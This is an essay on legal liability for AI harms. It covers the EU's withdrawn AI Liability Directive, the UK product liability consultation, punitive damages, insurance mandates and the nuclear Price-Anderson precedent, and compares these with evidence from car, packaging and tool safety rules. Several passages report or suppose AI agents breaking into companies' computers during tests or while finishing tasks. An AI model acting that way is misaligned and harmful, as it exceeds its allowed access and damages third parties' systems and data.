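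The proposal would have made compensation claims easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The court would also have presumed a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

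For example, an employer might use the CV-ranking program for a kind of job that the provider's instructions rule out, and the program might reject a well-qualified applicant. She could have asked for the records. If she then proved that the employer had ignored the instructions, she might not have needed to show exactly how this changed her score. European equality law already makes discrimination easier to prove but gives rejected applicants no general right to see the employer's evidence, so the disclosure rule would probably have helped her more than the presumption.

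In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations are plausible. Consumers with physical injuries lost little, since the Product Liability Directive gives them similar help with evidence and doesn't require them to prove fault.

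Businesses lost more than individuals when the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the victim is a company, its data are used for work, and the developer has not yet put the agent on the market. Any of these facts could defeat a claim under the Product Liability Directive. The company can still sue under national law, but it has to prove the developer's fault without the help the proposal would have given.

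### The October debate in Parliament

After several such break-ins, the European Parliament took up the subject again on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back, Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

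Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which don't apply yet. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also called the Act sufficient at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the centre-right is divided. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss was among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss, a German conservative, had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive.

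If an AI system makes a phone charger explode, the Product Liability Directive already lets the owner of the house claim without proving fault, so the example is a poor argument for a new law. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is a much better one, because the directive doesn't apply to products that have not reached the market or entered service. Waiting for it to take effect therefore won't help anyone harmed by an AI system during a test.

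The Product Liability Directive has not started to apply, so there are no judgments to show which claims fail under it, and legislators writing a new law now would have to guess. This is a better argument against a new law than the AI Act, which gives victims no right to compensation. National courts can also already hold careless developers liable, and a new law would mean that a small European start-up needs legal advice on yet another set of rules. These are good reasons to wait before changing the law on injuries to consumers, but weak reasons to leave testing out.

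Industry may not oppose every form of liability for AI. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

In October 2020 Parliament went further than either side's current position and called for strict liability for those who operate high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance. It would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The Commission kept fault-based liability in its 2022 proposal and planned to reconsider strict liability five years after the new rules took effect. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems in a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee.

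Strict liability would help the patient whose tumour the program missed, because she would no longer have to prove a defect. But the AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a bad guide to where strict liability should apply. The list includes hiring, where 2,000 people may apply for one job, and it would be absurd to compensate every applicant a program rejected. The list also omits agents that can break into computers, unless someone gives them a listed use. A strict liability law would need its own list, based on which systems can cause serious injury or intrusion.

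### The British consultation

The United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the EU's old directive into British law. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, asked whether the Act's definition of a product should include software. It provisionally answered yes when it opened a consultation on October 8, 2026.

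The main proposals in the Law Commission's *Product liability* would treat AI systems and the design features of social media and other online platforms as products. British courts would then not have to decide whether an app's design is a product, a question American judges have had to settle. Victims could claim for lost data and for damage to property they use partly for work. The Law Commission also proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm.

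In cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", courts could presume a defect unless the defendant disproved it, and there would be a risk-sharing mechanism. "Exceptional" sounds narrower than the EU's "excessive", but claimants in England may need less help because courts there already order extensive disclosure. The existing defences, including the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, would stay, with changes for digital products.

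The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, believes that courts can deal with harm from AI without new legislation by gradually extending existing precedents, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. English judges have done this with earlier technologies, but it takes years, somebody has to pay for the first test case, and claimants in negligence would still have to prove fault.

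The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so British victims will probably depend on the 1987 Act until at least 2028.

The UK government is also considering losses that consumer product liability leaves out. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that its October 2026 budget promises a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Consumer product liability, which compensates people for losses such as ruined laptops and lost family photos, would have covered very little of that. The government has not yet said whether it is considering a right to sue, legal duties for software vendors, or both.

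## Harms too large for any company to pay for

A large AI developer could pay for another hack like the one at Jaguar Land Rover. No developer could pay for an accident that killed a million people. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, uses the American regulators' figure of $10 million for the value of a life, which would put the deaths alone at $10 trillion. The argument that liability can't control risks of this size has four premises:

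1. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets.
2. Some disasters would leave nobody able to sue.
3. Courts award damages years after the decisions that led to the harm.
4. The people who run AI companies may give remote losses too little weight.

### How much care a firm leaves out

In Shavell's model, a firm that could do harm *h*, owns assets *y* and faces a chance *q* of a suit takes care as if the harm were only *q · min(h, y)*. Suppose accidents become exponentially less likely as the firm spends more on care, so that each extra $100 million cuts the chance by 63%. A firm that counts only part of the harm stops spending too soon, and the chance of an accident is then

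*h / (q · min(h, y))*

times what it should be.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and the firm that caused it would have $10 billion and a 50% chance of being sued. The harm is 20 times the $5 billion the firm could expect to pay. If the chance of an accident without precautions is 10%, the firm should spend $461 million on precautions, which would lower the chance to 0.1%. Instead it spends $161 million, which lowers the chance only to 2%. The firm saves $300 million but adds $1.9 billion to the expected harm.

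| Firm's assets | Multiple if a suit is certain | Multiple if the chance of a suit is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50 | 100 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 20 |
| $50 billion | 2 | 4 |
| $100 billion or more | 1 | 2 |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each. Most of the start-ups probably couldn't, because they owned little besides algorithms and staff loyalty, which victims can't collect. OpenAI's survival would have depended on whether its investors put in more money or tried to get out. These judgements rest on finances from mid-2025, which are out of date for companies growing this fast. Still, the premise that developers lack the assets to pay is clearly weaker for the four large companies than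 for the start-ups, at least until the harm reaches trillions of dollars.

The model also leaves out what owners lose when a company fails. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, far more than it could have raised by selling its assets, so they had a strong reason to avoid any accident that would bankrupt it. But they would lose the same $300 billion whether the accident did $50 billion of harm or $5 trillion, so fear of bankruptcy gives a company no reason to limit the harm from an accident that would bankrupt it anyway.

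### Missing plaintiffs, slow courts and optimistic founders

Weil told AXRP that some harms are "practically non-compensable". Human extinction is the extreme case, but a disaster that stopped the courts from working would also be non-compensable. A developer's managers would die in an extinction too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but much less than the deaths of eight billion people would justify.

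Delay is a weaker objection to liability. The last litigation over the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania ended in 2003, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A company that expects to pay $1 billion in ten years, and discounts future costs at 10% a year, treats the payment as $386 million today. Courts can offset much of this discount by adding interest, but they can do little to deter an executive who expects to have sold his shares by then.

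Trout argues that venture capital rewards founders who take large gambles, and that the founder who moves fastest is probably the one who most underestimates the danger. For a start-up, falling behind its rivals is also a more immediate threat than a rare disaster. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that guess is right, a law that only requires developers to hold more cash or insurance won't make them much more careful.

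### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay punitive damages when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been far worse. These damages would be added to the victim's compensation and would reflect the risk of harms so large that no one could collect compensation for them.

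Suppose an agent breaks into a water company's computers while trying to finish a task and does $2 million of damage. The jury concludes that when the developer released the agent, the developer should have foreseen a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would kill a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million each. If a release of this kind would cause four smaller accidents on average, the developer should pay a quarter of that, $250 million, for each one. The developer then faces $1 billion in expected damages even if the catastrophe never happens.

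Punitive damages can also exceed what a company can pay. Weil's illustration in the interview also includes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Counting only people now alive, that adds 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, which raises the award in each of the four cases by $20 billion. The firm with $10 billion couldn't pay even one of these awards. Awards also grow when warnings are rare. If there were only a 10% chance of a single smaller accident, the award for the original $1 billion risk would have to be $10 billion. Punitive damages therefore work best for risks that give frequent warnings and aren't too large.

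Juries would have to choose between experts who disagree widely about the probabilities. Weil replies that individual awards can be inaccurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. The legal obstacles are harder to overcome. Courts now require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and $250 million is 125 times the water company's loss. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

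Developers might also prevent the small harms that warn of larger ones without reducing the larger danger. A company could back up its customers' files so thoroughly that they never lost anything to its agent's mistakes, while the agent remained just as hard to control. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this objection and would award the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. The correction is sensible, but it requires the jury to estimate that reduction as well.

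Liability also depends on someone suing. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Hugging Face didn't sue after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, but worked with OpenAI on repairs instead. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the proposal fails for dangers that give no warning. He adds that liability has little influence on governments, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country.

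### Treating AI development like blasting

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes adding frontier AI development to the abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares it with blasting, because even careful developers can't make a model's safeguards perfect, just as careful blasting crews can't be sure where every piece of rock will land. Courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property, but the agent break-ins of 2026 mainly exposed data. Porcaro thinks courts could extend the doctrine to cover exposed data and that state legislatures could easily adopt it.

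Under the formula, if strict liability raised the chance of a successful suit from 50% to 100%, the firm with $10 billion would leave the risk at 10 times the right level instead of 20 times. The remaining gap comes entirely from the firm's limited assets, which a change in the rules of proof can't increase.

### Insurers as private regulators

Compulsory insurance directly addresses the problem of limited assets. If the same firm had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion, and the premium fell whenever it became more careful, the multiple would drop from 20 to about 7. Adding strict liability would reduce it to about 3.

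The premium may not reflect the firm's care so closely. A firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" only when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect clients, charge careless ones more, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse cover until they adopt a safeguard. Cyber insurers often require clients' staff to confirm logins on a second device. Car insurers developed crash tests before the American government did and later lobbied for compulsory airbags, so private regulation helped produce one of the best-known design mandates.

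Insurers don't always take this trouble. Trout finds that they work much harder on a few large policies than on thousands of small ones, and insurance people he spoke to put the dividing line at roughly $100 million of cover. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, as do mutuals, whose policyholders own them and so share the savings when accidents fall. Studies of pollution insurance show a similar pattern. Cover for large disasters, such as oil spills and leaks from waste tanks, seems to make firms more careful, while cover for frequent minor pollution has sometimes made them less so.

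An insurer can also save money by preventing lawsuits instead of accidents. Some cyber insurers have sent in lawyers who helped clients keep damaging findings out of view, which makes claims harder to prove without making the next breach less likely. Insurers gain less from this under strict liability, because victims don't have to prove carelessness to win. Insurance and strict liability therefore work better together.

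The other difficulty is pricing risks that insurers haven't considered. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about, even if the probabilities are very uncertain. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 in reasonable shape, but insurers that covered business interruption hadn't seriously considered long lockdowns and lost heavily. A new kind of AI failure could easily surprise insurers in the same way.

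### How insurers treat AI now

As of late 2025, the insurance brokers Trout describes expected ordinary policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as copyright claims and harm from false answers. Few policies mentioned AI, a situation insurers call "silent" exposure. Insurers remember that policies silent about hacking cost them money in the 2010s, and during 2025 they were adding AI exclusions. That November, the trade press reported that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

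Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Such losses suit insurance because the victim is easy to identify and the loss is easy to count. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI threats by whether policies cover, exclude or fail to mention them. Its six criteria for insurability include that losses are random, that insurers can assess their probability and severity, and that the largest possible loss is limited. A catastrophic AI accident fails at least the last two.

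Catastrophes are mostly uninsured already. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, which is $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Probably nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover.

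Trout therefore wants to require insurance only from the few most advanced developers, and only for named catastrophes. The policies would provide about $2 billion or more in cover and couldn't exclude the dangers insurers most want to avoid. Developers couldn't use an insurance company they own, since it wouldn't assess the risk independently. The government would encourage them to form a mutual insurer and, if they refused, could force insurers to cover them jointly. A broad mandate with low coverage limits would achieve much less, because insurers would wait for claims before studying the risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and has an interest in such mandates, though it didn't fund the study.

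A $2 billion policy would only reduce the firm's multiple from 20 to about 17. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from inspectors who find problems the developer has missed or ignored, and so far few people outside the developers could do that job. Weil would instead make the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk on his proposals. Being small would then not exempt a company with a dangerous model.

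Weil's two remedies also conflict. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, notes that limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, but Weil wants to expand them. An insurer can estimate the cost of repairing a water company's computers much more easily than it can predict how close a jury will think the city came to disaster.

### The nuclear precedent

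In the 1950s, private companies wouldn't build nuclear reactors without a limit on their liability, and insurers were unwilling to cover them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065. The act requires reactor owners to carry insurance, makes them share the cost of a large accident and caps their total liability. The regulator's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (eCFR, August 2026) gives the sums for each site and reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates the totals for 95 reactors.

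| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Each year, nuclear plant owners must prove they could make their payments, for instance with a bond or a bank's letter of credit. If an owner doesn't pay, the regulator can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from promising money it doesn't have. After a very serious release of radiation, plant owners give up most of their legal defences, which brings the system close to strict liability.

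The law has compensated people quickly at least once. According to the NRC, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses during the Three Mile Island accident, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and no American accident has exceeded the first layer of coverage. Paying for a large accident would take longer, because owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, and collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

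Critics call the cap a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service puts the public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster at over $90 billion and calculates that the American system would provide $47.8 billion for a similar accident at three reactors. Other countries also set limits, and Canada's is only C$1 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). Supporters answer that victims are better off with $16 billion they can count on than with a claim for $90 billion against a bankrupt utility. They are right about compensation, but they don't address the complaint about incentives.

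Price-Anderson gives reactor owners very weak incentives to prevent a disaster. All owners contribute equally per reactor, so the owner of the one that melts down pays no more per reactor into the second layer of coverage than any other owner. A company with a single reactor would pay at most $166 million, less than 0.2% of the cost of a $90 billion disaster. The owner would also lose the reactor. American Nuclear Insurers, which runs the pool, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums for what they find, but a site's average premium is only about $1.5 million a year, so a discount can't matter much to a utility. Reactor safety depends heavily on the licences, design rules and inspections of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Price-Anderson is good evidence that a dangerous industry can pool money for victims, but it gives little reason to think that liability can replace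 safety rules.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes adapting the idea to AI through a mutual in which frontier developers insure one another. It would add catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and spread any remaining liability across the industry. To match the reactor owners' $15 billion, five developers would each have to promise $3 billion, which the largest could afford. Each would have a reason to object when a rival became reckless. But AI developers compete much more directly than utilities do, and may refuse to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model. Their systems might also share a flaw, and then all the members would need the money at once.

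The comparison with nuclear reactors is weaker still because a reactor accident does most of its damage in one region, while a faulty AI model can do harm in many countries on the same day. Tran argues that such harm could be more than any one state could compensate, and questions whether taxpayers should cover private AI companies' liabilities as they do those of reactor operators.

### Criminal liability

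Slabe proposes a new corporate crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Under a British law of 2023, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to show that the company's AI system caused harm above a set threshold, including during internal use. They would not have to show what the system or any employee was thinking. The company would escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

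A fine on the company has the same limit as damages, because a bankrupt company can't pay either. Slabe relies more on public condemnation and on court orders that withdraw a model or put the company's safety programme under supervision. These measures have some force against a company of any size, although they would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

Executives can be imprisoned regardless of their company's assets. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe worked on workplace manslaughter laws under which managers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death. In 1943 and 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld convictions of executives for their companies' violations under a law that didn't require them to have known about the conduct. Personal liability might deter a founder who regards bankruptcy as an ordinary business risk. But this punishment also has a maximum,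 because a person can serve at most a lifetime in prison however many people die, and it won't deter someone who sincerely believes the danger is imaginary.

Employees of the Energy Department's nuclear reactor contractors can face criminal penalties for "knowingly and willfully" breaking safety rules, even if no disaster results. This approach requires someone to write the rules first.

### Mandates against a danger nobody has seen

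A fine for a missing safeguard, unlike damages, doesn't have to match the harm. In the $100 billion example, the firm left out $300 million of precautions, so an expected fine of $300 million would be more than enough to make it spend the money. Even if inspectors caught only one offender in ten, a fine of $3 billion would be enough, and a firm with $10 billion could pay it. The authority can also order a company to stop, even one with no money. Design mandates therefore clearly create better incentives than liability does against the largest risks.

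Design mandates require legislators to know more than liability does, because a legislature has to say what the $300 million should buy. Regulators who required airbags had decades of crashes to study, whereas even the leading AI companies don't know how to build safe systems, as Weil told AXRP. This is a strong objection to a rule that prescribes a particular training method, but a weaker one to a rule that requires a feature useful in many kinds of accident, much as a fire door works whatever started the fire. For example, legislators don't have to predict what a model will do wrong to impose shutdown duties, as the American bills do, or to require that hacking agents be tested on computers with no internet connection.

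Management-based rules can make developers look for dangers that nobody has listed. Trout would give insurers a similar duty, arguing that they handle a risk much better once somebody has identified it. In the 1990s, well-publicised fears that computers would fail on January 1, 2000 led insurers to exclude such losses and press their clients to repair their systems. A developer has less reason to search hard for dangers in its own product, since what it finds may delay a release.

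A limit on capabilities is the one mandate that could work against a danger nobody understands, because a model that is never built can't cause an accident. It would also do the most harm if it were a mistake. An unnecessary ban could deprive patients of a new medicine, whereas unnecessarily restricting a test computer's internet access wastes some engineers' time. Regulators also couldn't easily tell that the ban was a mistake, because they would have no accidents to study.

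## What product safety law shows about rules and lawsuits

There has been no AI catastrophe to study, but millions of people have had accidents with cars, medicines and power tools. Governments have used rules and lawsuits to try to reduce these dangers for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### The argument against fixed designs

The main argument against design mandates has three premises:

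1. The maker of a product knows more about it than a regulator does.
2. Products change faster than governments revise their rules.
3. A rule that requires one design keeps better designs off the market.

If all three are true, a design mandate will often require the wrong feature and go on requiring it for years.

American headlamp rules show how mandating a design can delay new technology. Until 1983, the federal standard allowed only sealed units of a few fixed sizes, although European drivers had long used lamps with replaceable bulbs. The standard later blocked adaptive headlamps, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle an oncoming driver. Toyota asked for permission to sell them in 2013, and regulators allowed them in 2022, after Congress had told them to.

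A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by requiring a result instead of a design. Before airbags became compulsory, the American crash-protection rule let carmakers meet it with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. Regulators can also revise an outdated rule, but this can be slow, and a revision for headlamps took nine years.

The first premise also matters less when a good design already exists but most makers ignore it. One firm's knowledge doesn't protect its rivals' customers, but a mandate can bring the design to every maker. To write that mandate, the regulator only has to recognise a good design, which is much easier than inventing one.

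### Half a century of car standards

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the American vehicle safety standards. According to its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. This overstates their effect, because the figure appears to include deaths prevented by safety features that carmakers fitted before the standards required them.

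*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates voluntary features from compulsory ones. It combines earlier estimates of how well each technology worked in real crashes with the cost of the parts, which engineers found by taking them apart. It also counts the extra fuel that heavier cars burn.

| Safety features, 1968–2019 | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar | Benefit per dollar, economic losses only |
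|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted voluntarily | $464 billion | $6.4 trillion | $13.80 | $3.10 |
| Fitted because of the standards | $586 billion | $10.9 trillion | $18.60 | $3.90 |
| All | $1.05 trillion | $17.3 trillion | $16.50 | $3.50 |

Most of the benefit comes from the value the study assigns to life and health. The last column excludes that value and counts only avoided losses such as medical bills, missed work and damaged cars. Even then, the benefits are almost four times the cost of the standards.

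Voluntary adoption of a safety feature is hard to distinguish from compulsory adoption. A carmaker that fits a feature two years before the legal deadline may be complying early or may fear lawsuits, and one that waits for the deadline might have fitted the feature a year later anyway. NHTSA is also evaluating its own work, which could bias its findings.

In a 1975 paper, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that the first standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. Drivers seemed to be having more accidents, though less harmful ones, and killing more pedestrians. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, he calls the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of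 work" but stands by the theory, and notes that economists still debate the size of the effect.

Later research mostly finds that the effect is small. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but far too little to cancel the protection. Critics also objected that Peltzman had not properly separated cars from motorcycles, which the car standards did not make safer.

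Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because American states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts save lives, though significantly fewer than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with 22 more years of data. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers took more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but the main models show no such increase. Some alternative versions, including a few that give populous states more weight, do show one, so a small Peltzman effect remains possible.

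Belt-use laws regulate drivers, not carmakers, so they are a better test of Peltzman's theory than of his claim about the 1966 rules. They also show a weakness of design mandates, because the law had required seat belts in American cars since the 1960s, but belts protect only the people who wear them.

### Bottle caps and stolen phones

In 1972 the American government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which now runs the programme, has extended it to about 30 kinds of medicine and household product. According to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*, these products killed 216 children under five in 1972 and about 24 a year from 2016 to 2018. The caps don't account for the whole decline, since emergency medicine improved over the same period.

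*The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) modelled children's death rates from 1964 to 1992, allowing for the general fall in accidental deaths and for changes in how many drugs people took. Child-resistant packaging appeared to cut children's deaths from prescription drugs by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths over 19 years. Rodgers worked for the CPSC, and a model of national trends can't rule out every other cause.

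The economist Kip Viscusi was much more sceptical of safety caps. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he pointed out that a cap does no good if parents find it hard to open and leave it off. His *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) found no downward shift in poisonings from products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. Viscusi's explanation was that the caps had lulled parents into being careless with medicines in general.

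Viscusi and Rodgers may both be partly right. Viscusi counted poisonings, while Rodgers counted deaths, studied other drugs and had many more years of data. A cap could prevent a death without preventing a poisoning, since a toddler who struggles with it for five minutes might still swallow some tablets, but perhaps two instead of twenty.

The cap rule requires a result, and the test for that result had a flaw that made Viscusi's problem worse. Most children in a test group had to fail to open the package and most adults had to succeed, but the adults were all between 18 and 45. A package could pass even if older people with arthritis could not open it and so left the cap off. In 1995 the CPSC switched to adult testers aged 50 to 70, a sensible change that came more than twenty years after the first caps.

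In 2014 Minnesota and California set a precedent by passing "kill switch" laws, which required new smartphones to have a means of disabling them after a theft. The phone's owner operates this switch, whereas the federal AI bill would let an official order a shutdown.

In February 2015, officials announced that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced such a lock, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved. These figures are good evidence that the lock reduced thefts, but they reveal little about the effect of the laws, which covered only phones made from July 2015, while Apple had added its lock in September 2013. Prosecutors were already campaigning for a lock by then, so the prospect of a law may have led Apple to act sooner.

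Earlier figures give a reason to require every phone maker to include the lock. According to the New York attorney general's office, robberies of Apple devices in the city fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year before, while robberies and thefts from people carrying Samsung phones rose by more than 40%. Most Samsung phones had no lock yet. Samsung's growing sales may explain part of the rise, but some thieves had probably switched brands, in which case Apple's lock shifted some thefts from its own customers to Samsung's. Thieves have since adapted again. London's police now record tens of thousands of phone thefts a year, and gangs ship many of the phones abroad.

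### Whether lawsuits make products safer

There is less evidence that lawsuits improve safety. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that lawsuits add little to the safety of widely sold products, because customers avoid brands with a bad reputation and regulators already set rules. They reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and the whooping-cough vaccine and found no convincing evidence that liability had made any of them safer, though it had made the vaccine much more expensive. Because litigation is so expensive and insurance often covers victims' losses, they doubt that product liability is worth having for such products.

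John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They object that weak evidence from three industries doesn't show that liability has no effect. Customers and regulators often learn of a danger because somebody sued, so reputation and regulation would work less well without lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky also think that a person hurt by a defective product has a right to hold the maker to account, and that a payment from the person's own insurer doesn't satisfy that right.

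Goldberg and Zipursky are right that three industries are too few to support a general conclusion. But Polinsky and Shavell need to show only that product liability improves safety too little to justify its cost, and nobody has shown that the improvement is large. Their case against liability is strongest for widely sold, closely regulated products like cars, and much weaker for harm to bystanders, who can't protect themselves by choosing another brand.

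Liability can also make users less careful, much as Peltzman thought safety rules did. Since 1994, federal law has barred most lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age. Owners and pilots who could no longer sue the maker apparently took more care. The study can't show whether liability improves designs, because these aircraft were designed at least 18 years earlier.

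Another worry is that liability discourages invention. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined this in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Vitek made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke apart in patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents on each implant. Silicone breast implants led to similar suits against other suppliers. Several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patenting of implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. Congress gave suppliers special protection in 1998.

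A count of patents doesn't prove that patients were worse off, since some of the missing implants might have failed too. Liability doesn't always reduce invention, either. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that limits on doctors' malpractice liability reduced patenting of medical devices, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. The implant suppliers were in an unusually bad position because they faced enormous legal risks in a market where they made almost no money.

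### A table saw and a jury

A table saw's circular blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes the wood towards it. About 49,000 Americans a year need medical treatment after touching the blade, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Roughly one in eleven of these injuries is an amputation, and amputations account for more than half of the injuries' $4 billion annual cost.

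In 1999 Stephen Gass invented SawStop, a brake for table saw blades. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. Flesh conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and triggers the brake, which stops the blade and makes it drop below the table. The user gets a small cut and has to buy a new blade and a $95 brake cartridge. Gass showed the invention to Ryobi in 2000 and to other large manufacturers. None adopted it, and Gass's company began selling its own saws.

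In April 2005 Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a floor when his hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179. Osorio sued, arguing that the saw was defective without a device like Gass's, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million. The jury also found him 35% at fault, but this didn't reduce the award because he had won on a warranty claim as well as a negligence claim.

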